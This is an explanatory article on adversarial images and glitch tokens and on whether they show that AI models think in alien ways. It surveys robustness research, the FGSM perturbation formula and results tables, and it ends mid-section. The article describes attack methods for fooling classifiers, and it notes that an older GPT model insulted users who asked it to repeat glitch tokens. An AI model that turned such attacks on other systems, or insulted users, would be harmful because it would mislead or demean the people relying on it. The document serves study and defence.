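# Adversarial examples and anomalous tokens as evidence of inhuman features in AI models

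## The two oddities and the argument built on them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that an AI model gives a wrong answer while a person sees no relevant change. An anomalous token, also called a glitch token, is a piece of text that makes a language model behave erratically. Researchers described adversarial examples in image classifiers in 2013 and anomalous tokens in OpenAI's GPT models in early 2023. Writers on AI have since cited both as evidence that models reach human-looking answers by inhuman means. The two have different mechanisms, so evidence about one settles little about the other.

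### A panda and a string of text

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Researchers call this kind of change a perturbation. The two pictures look the same, but an image classifier called GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". Its confidence in the wrong label was 99.3 percent, according to the philosopher Cameron Buckner. His paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) supplies much of the vocabulary used below.

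An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture as a list of numbers, computes a score for each possible label, and outputs the label with the highest score. The scores depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the program runs on pictures that people have labeled, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong each answer is. The training procedure uses calculus to find the direction of change in each weight that would lower the loss, nudges the weight that way, and repeats the process many times. Nothing in the procedure specifies what a panda is. The model can learn to use any feature that lowers the loss, where a feature is a quantity computed from the input that helps predict the label. A useful feature for pandas could come from the black patches around the eyes, or from a faint regularity in the fine grain of the pixels, spread across the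 whole picture, that no person would notice.

The calculus that trains a classifier also serves to attack it. An attacker holds the weights fixed and asks how each pixel value should change to make the loss go up. Goodfellow and colleagues used the formula

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the weights, J the loss and η the perturbation. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the effect of each pixel value on the loss, and the sign function keeps only its direction, so every value moves up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever way does more harm. Such small steps suffice because they add up. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have an average size of m, the perturbation can move the score by ε × m × n. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out, which is why a classifier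 can shrug off a grainy photograph and still fail on a perturbation that nobody can see.

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary of whole words, word fragments, punctuation marks and some stranger strings. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later computation. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the rest of the model as it learns to predict the next token, and Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found that tokens with related meanings tend to end up with embeddings close together. The model's input doesn't include a word's spelling, and a common word gets a single embedding however many letters it has.

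The string " SolidGoldMagikarp", including the leading space, is a single token. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat it, ChatGPT reliably answered "distribute" over many attempts. When asked to repeat " TheNitromeFan", it answered "182". An older OpenAI model responded to similar requests with evasions and occasional insults. By February 14, 2023, ChatGPT had apparently stopped behaving this way. A child can copy an unfamiliar word letter by letter, but the model had only the token's embedding to work from, and the usual explanation is that training had hardly adjusted that embedding.

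### From odd behavior to an alien mind

One drawing has done a lot to spread the idea that such failures expose something inhuman in the models. On December 30, 2022, the Twitter user @TetraspaceWest posted a picture of GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a shapeless, many-eyed monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, next to the same monster holding up a small smiley-face mask. The mask stands for the later training on human feedback that makes a chatbot polite. O'Toole (2024), in *Meme in AI*, reads the mask as a superficial alteration to a creature that nobody understands.

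Lambert's course slides, *What's With the Shoggoths?*, give the anomalous token " SolidGoldMagikarp" as an example of a chatbot's persona slipping, so that onlookers feel they have glimpsed what lies underneath. The explainer *What is a shoggoth?* goes further and presents the "distribute" reply as a model revealing its "alien" nature. Scott Alexander had already written in *Janus Simulators* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that ChatGPT was no more advanced than earlier models and only hid their shared alien nature better. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, make the general claim in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book: "AIs appear to be psychologically alien."

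Writers have used similar language about adversarial images. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) raises the worry that a classifier trained to recognize birds has instead learned "a squiggly alien set" of pictures that includes obvious non-birds and excludes obvious birds, although its author ends up leaning toward the view that better training can fix the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier made a different complaint, comparing classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on natural pictures but fails on others. Their comparison implies that nothing lies behind a classifier's good performance, whereas on the alien reading something strange does.

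Few of these writers explain why the odd behavior would imply a strange mind. In 2024 a user of the forum LessWrong asked for such an argument in *What is the best argument that LLMs are shoggoths?*, and several replies doubted that the claim was clear enough to argue about. The same user rejected one proposed piece of evidence, the outbursts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, because being manipulative or nasty is pretty human. That seems right, and it applies to anomalous tokens too. "You're a jerk" is an ordinary human insult, but it is an odd response to a request to copy a word.

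A reconstruction of the argument needs three premises:

1. The model responds to something people do not respond to.
2. The response reflects something the model learned, and not a defect.
3. What the model learned there also governs its ordinary behavior.

The conclusion is that the model's cognition is alien, meaning that it processes ordinary inputs in ways fundamentally unlike human thought, even when its answers look human. This does not require a hidden character with plans of its own. *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* (2023) objects that the monster drawing suggests a single coherent entity behind the mask. That is a fair objection to the drawing, but the argument's three premises concern only how a model turns inputs into outputs.

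Models do seem to respond to something people ignore in the panda case, since an altered image counts as an adversarial example only if people see no relevant change. But the gap between models and people may be narrower than it looks for some other kinds of adversarial image. Buckner cites experiments by Zhou and Firestone (2019), who showed people images made to fool classifiers and asked them to guess the computer's label. People beat chance on most of the images tested.

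The argument depends more on the premise about learning. Every device fails on some input, and a failure need not reveal an alien method. A calculator with a stuck key still does ordinary arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues supported the premise by noting that classifiers with different designs, trained on different portions of the data, often fail on the same adversarial example. This would be unlikely if each failure came from a flaw peculiar to one classifier. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) later reported experiments suggesting that perturbations exploit patterns that predict the labels of ordinary pictures. The evidence from anomalous tokens counts against the premise, because a model's response to a token that seldom or never appeared in its training reveals little about what it learned.

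In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to how Yudkowsky and Soares generalize from unusual inputs. They report that the pair cite the alien behavior of current models on exotic inputs, such as prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. They answer that this shows little about future superintelligent systems, because there is no reason to expect an environment that picks those systems' inputs adversarially. The objection has some force against predictions about future conduct, but less against claims about how a model works now. Optical illusions are also contrived and rare, yet psychologists learn about normal eyesight from them because the same mechanisms produce both the illusion and normal sight. Anyone who argues from pandas or glitch tokens has to show that a model's odd and ordinary responses likewise come from the same mechanisms.

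### Signal, noise and artifact

The premise about learning allows two options, a real lesson or a defect. Buckner thinks the debate over adversarial examples has been stuck in a similar choice, between signal and noise, and adds a third option, the artifact.

Noise is the simplest case. A network may fit accidental quirks of its training pictures that do not help it with new ones. If perturbations worked only by exploiting these quirks, they would be evidence of a slight flaw in training and little else.

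At the other extreme, a pattern may be entirely real but detectable only by what Buckner calls "alien" perception. Most people have three types of color-detecting cell in the eye, while many animals and some people have four. A bird with four can see sharp contrasts in a rival's plumage that looks uniformly drab to most humans, and a biologist who ignored those contrasts might never understand the mating display. This example also shows a gap in the three-premise argument. A person with four-color vision responds to something most people miss, the response is not a defect, and it shapes that person's everyday sight, yet we do not call that person's mind alien. A difference in what a system can detect is therefore not enough to show that it is "fundamentally unlike human thought".

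An artifact is a systematic pattern produced by the interaction of an instrument with the world. In a photograph with lens flare, the bright discs carry information about where the sun was, but there were no discs in the scene. The Doppler effect is a similar case in hearing. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn sounds the same note throughout. The change depends so regularly on the train's motion relative to the listener that weather radar uses the same effect to measure the speed of approaching rain. A listener who didn't know about the effect would conclude that the driver had changed the note.

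Buckner's most precise example is the Gibbs phenomenon, from the mathematics of signals. Engineers often approximate a signal with a Fourier series, which adds up smooth waves of different frequencies. When the signal jumps from one level to another, the sum overshoots the new level before it settles. Adding more waves confines the overshoot to a narrower space beside the jump, but with any finite number of waves its peak stays at about 9 percent of the jump's height. The overshoot is an excellent guide to where the jump is but a bad guide to the signal's value there. It would work well for timing heartbeats, but reading the heart's voltage off its peak to set a pacemaker could do serious harm.

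So a pattern can predict correctly in every test without being a property of the thing observed. A classifier's features might be like this. A quantity produced by how a network processes images could correlate with pandas across millions of ordinary photographs, and the network would be right to use it by the standard of its training. An attacker could then shift that quantity without changing anything about the panda.

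If that is what happens, the premise about learning is half true. The response is learned and systematic, but it reveals more about how the network works than about any hidden order in the world. Humans have artifacts too. Buckner describes a forest on a cycling route in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a visual migraine, a jagged, shimmering arc that spreads across the field of view. This happened nowhere else during that stay, so the arc predicted the forest perfectly even though it wasn't part of the forest. A network with its own artifacts would differ from us, but perhaps only in the way that two cameras produce different artifacts.

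People's inability to see a feature also doesn't prove that it is spurious. Buckner connects this point to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined before t fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", so the puzzle is why we should expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine replied that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that favors useful properties like green, but he also expected mature science to outgrow that sense. Buckner suggests that neural networks, which did not inherit it, may offer science another starting point.

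The definition of an artifact is not always clear-cut, and telling artifacts from real but inscrutable patterns is harder still. J. J. Abrams wanted lens flares in *Star Trek*, for example, so there they are part of the picture. Besides a catalog of the kinds of feature that networks use, Buckner proposes two practical checks. The first is to study the same question with many different methods, as sociologists do when they trust none of their surveys completely, and to trust a feature more if it keeps appearing. This works only if the methods differ in the right respects. Agreement among similar networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may share an artifact, just as any camera with a glass lens can produce flare. The second check is to intervene. Medicine that stopped the migraine would remove the arc but leave the forest unchanged, which marks the arc as an artifact. If changing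 a pattern that a network had found in a protein chain made the protein fold differently, that would be strong evidence that the pattern belonged to the protein.

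## Predictive image patterns that people do not notice

The argument for alien cognition holds only if perturbations exploit something that a classifier learned from ordinary pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this by training networks on perturbed pictures whose labels looked wrong to people and matched only the perturbations (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, 2019). The networks still learned to classify ordinary pictures.

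### Useful features that break easily

Their definitions cover a task with two classes, where the label y is either +1 or −1. Each feature f turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average over all pictures is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E stands for the average over pictures. In other words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is also robust if the correlation survives an attack:

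E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may apply to x, and the minimum means the attacker picks the worst perturbation for each picture separately. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust.

Suppose a picture has 1,000 pixels, and each pixel equals 0.05y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where y is the label, either +1 or −1. A single pixel's sign matches the label only about 52 percent of the time. The sum of all the pixels has a mean of 50y and a standard deviation of about 32, so its sign matches the label about 94 percent of the time. If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.1 against the label, the change is only a tenth of the size of the noise, but it moves the mean of the sum from 50y to −50y, and accuracy falls to about 6 percent. The correlation between the sum and the label goes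 from about 0.85 to −0.85. A single pixel equal to 2y plus the same noise would be a robust feature, because its sign would match the label 97.7 percent of the time before the attack and 97.1 percent after it.

Ordinary training does not favor the lone pixel over the sum, but adversarial training does. At each step, an attack finds a harmful perturbation of the current picture and the network trains on the perturbed version, so a feature that the attacker can reverse no longer helps the network classify pictures correctly.

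### Filtering the training pictures

Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make pictures in which only robust features predict the label, because nobody can list the robust features of a real photograph and delete the rest. The network's second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers that the network combines to score each label. For every training picture x, they took another picture at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 small steps until its list nearly matched the list for x. They then gave the result x's label. The features that the adversarially trained network uses still predict the label in these pictures. Anything else left over from the random starting picture has no connection to the label, so a new network gains nothing by learning it.

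They trained a new network on this "robustified" set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained network as the filter. The attacks had a size limit of 0.25 or 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over a picture alters each pixel value by about 2 brightness levels out of 255.

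| How the network was trained | Accuracy, no attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robustified pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Training on the robustified pictures gave a network some robustness, even though its training included no attacks. It was much less robust than the adversarially trained network, partly because robustified pictures differ from normal ones. When the test pictures were also robustified, the new network scored 62.5 percent under the smaller attack. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, which is evidence against the idea that the pictures merely encoded the filter's weights.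 Vulnerability therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Another experiment bears more directly on what perturbations contain. It went as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the original pictures in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training picture, and perturb the picture slightly until the classifier gives that answer.
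3. Relabel the picture with the target class.
4. Train a new network on the relabelled pictures alone, and test it on untouched pictures with their correct labels.

To a person, the photographs in the new training set look nearly unchanged but badly labeled. Ilyas and colleagues made one version with randomly chosen target labels, which occasionally match the true class, and a second in which each class got the label of the next class on the list. Frog follows dog in CIFAR-10's usual order, so every dog in the second version is labeled "frog". They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups larger photographs into nine kinds of animal.

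| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10 percent. The new networks also did well on a separately collected test set, CIFAR-10.1, scoring 55 percent with random targets and 44 percent with fixed ones. If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first classifier that were unrelated to real frogs, a network that learned from them should have failed to recognize real frogs.

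Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the perturbations in the random-target version might also add faint robust features, which a new network could learn from. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier, trained a simple model on the random-target set using only those features, and got 23.5 percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test pictures. Goh presents this as at least 23.5 of 88 points of accuracy, but 88 is the Restricted ImageNet score. The matching CIFAR-10 score is 63.3, so the share is larger than Goh's comparison suggests. More complex robust features might explain more of the accuracy.

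Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the point in *Discussion and Author Responses* and said it was one of their main reasons for making the fixed-target set. Their example was a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. When the new labels are random, the feature is initially unrelated to them, so an attack that shifts it by 0.1 toward the new label creates a weak but real correlation. With fixed labels, the feature is already strongly correlated with the wrong label, and a shift of 0.1 is too small to reverse that.

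The fixed-target result is the stronger evidence, despite the lower score, because everything a person can see in that training set points to the wrong label. A network that relied on visible features would label real dogs as frogs and score worse on the test than one that guessed. Goh's simple model did this when trained on the fixed-target set, scoring 6.8 percent. The full network gave the true label for 43.7 percent of test pictures and the shifted label, frog for dog, for 16.2 percent. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the resulting network gave the true label for 5.8 percent and the shifted label for 65.5 percent. So the new networks could learn from the visible animals, but they mostly learned from something else when the perturbations came from a normal classifier.

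### Transfer and the "human phenomenon"

Non-robust features would also explain transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model fools another. Similar pictures contain the same predictive patterns, and networks trained on them probably learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses such a pattern should then fool every network that learned it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network architectures on a fixed-target set made with ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from this set were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples when they were trained normally instead. But five is a small sample, and the same result could arise if some architectures process images more like ResNet-50 than others do. In that case, the shared patterns might be what Buckner calls artifacts.

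Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a fundamentally "human" phenomenon. They argue that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well. People decide which changes to a picture count as small, and are then surprised when a small change greatly affects the classifier's output.

Ilyas and colleagues formalize the idea for two classes whose members form overlapping clouds of points, with the same bell-curve spread around each center. The limit on the attacker's changes treats a step of 0.2 as the same size in every direction. Relative to the data, that step is large in a direction where members of a class differ by only 0.1, and small where they differ by 1. The best classifier for unattacked data measures distance relative to this spread, and they prove that its vulnerability comes from the mismatch between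 its measure and the attacker's. For a fixed total spread, the vulnerability is lowest when the clouds are round and the mismatch disappears. Adversarial training blends the two measures, which makes the classifier more stable but loses some useful information.

This account explains well why nothing in ordinary training rules out adversarial examples. It does less to make classifiers seem familiar, because they still respond to something people ignore. On this account, they learned it from ordinary pictures and were not wrong to do so. The team also says that some adversarial examples may come from bugs, and that a pattern's presence in the data does not guarantee that every network will learn it.

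### Whether people respond to the same patterns

All this assumes that people do not respond to the patterns. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They gave each of ten networks an added layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does, then made perturbations that fooled all ten at once. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast noise, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations changed pixel values by 32 levels out of 255, enough to notice on the screen.

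Any blemish might cause errors in such a hurried task, so the researchers also showed pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. Participants made more mistakes with the upright version. In another condition, neither available label was correct. For example, participants had to label an airplane perturbed toward "dog" as either a cat or a dog. They chose the perturbation's target more often than chance, which a loss of picture quality alone would not explain. The effect was modest, lowering accuracy by less than 10 percent compared with clean pictures. With unlimited time, people could generally recognize what the perturbed pictures showed.

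Many of the same researchers later removed the time limit and shrank the perturbations. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) let people look for as long as they liked at two altered copies of one photograph, such as a picture of an omelet. In one experiment, with 389 participants, one copy might be perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and people had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other blocks, more like a truck. They tended to choose the copy perturbed toward the class they were asked about. Because their answers changed with the question, they weren't simply picking the more distorted copy.

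At the smallest perturbation size, 2 levels out of 255, people's choices matched the perturbation on 52 percent of trials. The choices of a network not used to make the perturbations matched on 85.3 percent. Chance is 50 percent, so people do respond to the perturbations, but much less than the network does. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the overlap to complex statistical regularities of natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to. This fits the idea that perturbations carry real information about the classes, at least in part.

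The guessing experiments that Buckner cites come from Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). The best known used 48 "fooling" images, which are not slightly altered photographs but abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. When 200 participants chose between the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74 percent of the time. Other experiments used altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures, and most participants beat chance in each.

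Agreement above chance can still be very weak, however. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed Zhou and Firestone's data and found that when people chose from all 48 labels, they agreed with the network on about 10 percent of images, against 2 percent by chance. Zhou and Firestone had reported that about 90 percent of participants agreed with the machine at above-chance rates, but about 45 percent would do so by guessing at random. Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments with more closely matched labels. For an image that the network called a volcano because of a glowing orange curve, the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". With choices like these, agreement fell to 28.5 percent, close to the 25 percent expected by chance. People had apparently been ruling out labels by color and rough shape.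 For static-like images that the team generated to fool two networks, agreement was at chance.

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) looked for recognizable shapes in the perturbations themselves. They attacked each of 200 photographs with 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies per network, and averaged the 2,700 resulting perturbations. The average often showed the outline of the object. Participants who saw only this pattern, rescaled to make it visible, named the photograph's class 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance.

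These attacks were designed only to make the networks wrong, and the pattern that emerged was a kind of negative of the object already in the photograph, which lowers its contrast, rather than a picture of the wrong answer. Attacks that targeted a specific wrong class added recognizable details when the two classes were similar, such as a bigger, redder crest that made a hen look like a cock. When the classes were very different, such as a car and a snake, the networks' perturbations tended to cancel out.

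Menn and colleagues suggest that recognizable details help explain why networks learn from the relabelled sets. This is plausible for random targets, where Goh found leakage, but less plausible for fixed targets, because faint frog-like details would have to outweigh a clearly visible dog.

### Limits of eyesight and differences in concepts

A person may fail to respond to a pattern because the eye never picks it up, or because the brain receives it but does not treat it as a sign of anything. Only the second case is strong evidence about how people and machines think. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the famous panda picture, and they attribute this to the limits of eyesight and screens. They note that in many such images, the perturbation is too small to change any pixel value that a monitor displays.

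Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because some attacks fool networks by changing an object's color or pose, which people see clearly but ignore. People also see no meaningful structure in the panda perturbation when it is magnified enough to be visible, as Elsayed and colleagues observe, so sharper eyesight alone would not let them see the gibbon.

People might learn to recognize these patterns with practice. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with static-like images, people improved over eight trials. None of these studies trained people on thousands of magnified, labeled perturbations, so they can't show that the patterns are beyond human learning. Zhou and Firestone add that a person can say a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one, whereas a classifier has to choose a label from its list. Some of the apparent difference between human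 and classifier concepts may come from this forced choice.

Networks trained to resist attack allow a cleaner comparison, because their perturbations tend to make sense to people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter photographs, then showed people each one for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose from nine animal labels. At the largest perturbation size they focused on, ten times the limit used in training their most effective network, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the perturbations were designed to make people see a particular animal, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had no such targeted effect. Human vision is therefore less stable than most people assume,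 but the changes that mislead it differ from those that mislead an ordinary classifier. Once people see a different animal, the picture no longer counts as an adversarial example in the sense used here.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that adversarial training does not necessarily give a network human categories. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four robust classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty participants chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched participants' choices on 48.6 to 51.3 percent of trials for the pictures made with it, while the majority choice of other participants matched them on 85.0 to 86.8 percent.

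The classifiers' average had to be 50 percent, because on every picture one of the pair agreed with the participant and the other did not. One classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. Poor eyesight can't explain that gap, since the participants saw the pictures well enough to agree about what was in them. People and classifiers differ in which visible features they use to decide the category, and this difference remains after training has removed much of the classifiers' sensitivity to tiny perturbations.

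## Whether the patterns belong to the data or to the network

A network that learns to recognize real frogs from perturbed photos of dogs must be learning something useful from the perturbations. But another network made those perturbations after training on thousands of correctly labeled frogs, so the useful information might describe either faint patterns in photographs or that other network. This matters to the argument for alien cognition because a pattern in photographs is a fact about the world that a network can learn, while a peculiarity of one network may only be a defect.

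### Learning from another network's mistakes

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) got a similar result without perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, which gave it 63.1 percent accuracy on the test pictures. Wallace then took the 18,768 training pictures that the network got wrong, labeled each with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on those alone. Every label was false, yet the new network classified 49.7 percent of the test pictures correctly.

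In another version, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digits to pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing and these labels then recognized 91 percent of real handwritten digits. Wallace concludes that wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are a special case of this.

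Engstrom and colleagues reply that the leak must consist of features rather than copied weights, because the experiments also worked across architectures. They give the example of a half-trained network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so calls a horse in a green field a frog. A new network trained on this mistake learns the same association, which also helps it recognize real frogs.

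That answers well whether the features are useful, but not where they come from. Wallace's smallest experiment used 32 random points in a square with random labels, so there was no pattern to find. A network memorized all 32 labels. Wallace moved the points until the network's answers flipped, then trained a new network on the moved points with the flipped labels. The new network gave the original label for 23 of the 32 original points, although none of its training labels matched the originals. The adversarial examples had passed on part of what the first network had memorized. Ilyas and colleagues, however, tested their networks on new pictures, where this kind of memorization would not have helped.

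Two theoretical results also bear on where the features come from. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves that, for one simple type of network, training on mislabeled adversarial examples leads to the same predictions as training on correctly labeled clean examples. The proof holds for any distribution of data, so it does not require photographs to contain faint patterns that people miss. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that a simple linear rule can sort perturbations by label even when they come from a two-layer network with random weights. Such a network has not been trained to recognize frogs, so its perturbations could not teach another network to recognize them. But the result shows that a perturbation can contain an easily learned signal that does not come from photographs.

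### Usefulness under other kinds of training

Buckner proposed trusting a feature more if it keeps appearing when researchers use different methods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, using ordinary training with labels and three methods that learn from pictures without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to describe two altered copies of a picture in similar ways, masked image modeling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise.

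Li and colleagues used the filtering method of Ilyas and colleagues to make two sets of pictures. In one, only robust features predicted the label. The other relied on a normally trained network's features, which are largely non-robust. They trained networks on each set by each training method, then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal descriptions of the pictures. They measured the classifier's accuracy as a percentage of what the same training method reached with the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the robust set kept at least 79 percent under every method, while the non-robust set kept only 31 percent under the worst one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, the lowest figures were 67 and 13 percent, though the non-robust set kept 64.5 percent when training used labels.

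Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well among three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training and are not truly useful.

This sets a high bar for usefulness. Each picture in the non-robust set still looks like the random photograph it started as, and a method that learns without labels is unlikely to preserve a faint pattern when it can describe the visible contents. The low scores may therefore mean only that the pattern is faint. The transfer result is harder to explain this way. It suggests that the brittle patterns a network uses depend heavily on its training task, not only on which patterns the photographs contain.

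### Fragments of recognizable features

Non-robust features may also be less foreign than they look. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A small perturbation can imitate such a part. The texture of a dog's nose may mean nothing to a person on its own, but it still predicts "dog" because it is part of a dog. Springer and colleagues call these features "entangled" with robust ones.

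To test whether non-robust features are unrelated to robust ones, researchers trained a classifier on perturbed pictures with consistently shifted labels, so that only non-robust features pointed to the right class. They then tested it on pictures in which only the features of an adversarially trained network predicted the label. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, the classifier would have had no useful information in these pictures. It should even have scored below chance, because its training had linked visible features to the wrong labels.

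On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the classifier scored 22 to 24 percent, compared with 11 percent by chance. On CIFAR-10 it scored 11 to 14 percent, compared with 10 percent by chance. The CIFAR-10 margin is small, and an ordinary classifier scored 56 to 80 percent on the same pictures, so entanglement may account for only part of what networks use. Springer and colleagues claim only that "at least some" non-robust features are of this kind.

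Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class also transferred much better to other networks when the network used to make them was slightly robust. This would make sense if a little adversarial training removes features peculiar to one network and keeps those tied to visible parts of objects, which other networks also learn. A classifier that identifies dogs by nose texture, for example, is relying on a real property of dogs, even if it is an unusual one to use.

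### Adversarial bugs

Some adversarial examples do seem to be plain defects. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found a way to make them on purpose. An ordinary attack that pushes a dog toward "airplane" may make the picture bluer, because airplanes often appear against the sky. Blue is a real clue, so other networks may respond to it as well. To keep such clues out, Nakkiran trained ten extra networks of the same design as the target network f, each from different random starting weights. The attack then changed the picture x to lower

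L(f, x, target label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true label)

where L is the loss and the fᵢ are the ten extra networks. The first term falls as f comes closer to giving the wrong answer. The second rises if the other networks become less sure of the right one. Making the dog bluer would lower the first term but raise the second. The attack therefore favors weaknesses that f does not share with the other networks, and these are adversarial bugs.

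Nakkiran compared this attack with a standard one, letting each change pixel values by up to 8 levels out of 255, and also repeated the experiment in which every class gets the label of the next class on the list.

| Result on CIFAR-10 | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
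| Network trained on the relabelled examples gives the true label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Network trained on the relabelled examples gives the shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network trained on bugs learned what a person would learn from those pictures, which is that dogs are labeled "frog". This result also weakens Wallace's objection, because it shows that training on a network's errors is not enough to transfer its knowledge. The labels in both training sets matched the attacked network's predictions, but only the standard set transferred much of what that network had learned.

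Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile when the data contain no fragile pattern. Each picture in this test was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten was wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple linear rule can withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. A network was trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it had memorized nearly all the labels, including wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then changed its answer for almost every test picture. The same network was robust when training stopped after one pass. To fit a mislabeled white picture, a network has to answer differently for it than for the nearly identical, correctly labeled pictures around it, so an attacker can change the answer by changing the pixels very slightly.

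Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs, but reply that others come from useful features, so fixing bugs will not make networks robust. They also count Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since the examples that failed to transfer were also useless as training data. The two sides agree that both kinds of adversarial example exist. Nakkiran's attack can't show how often ordinary attacks produce bugs, because it was designed to produce them.

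### The mix in ordinary attacks

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how many adversarial examples exploit patterns in the data and how many exploit bugs in a particular network. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different starting weights. They averaged the four networks' outputs for the original picture and again for the adversarial example, and measured the distance between the two averages. They divided this by the usual distance between the outputs for ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the perturbation barely affects the other networks, so it probably exploits a bug. A score of 1 means that it changes their outputs as much as replacing a picture of a dog with a picture of a frog would.

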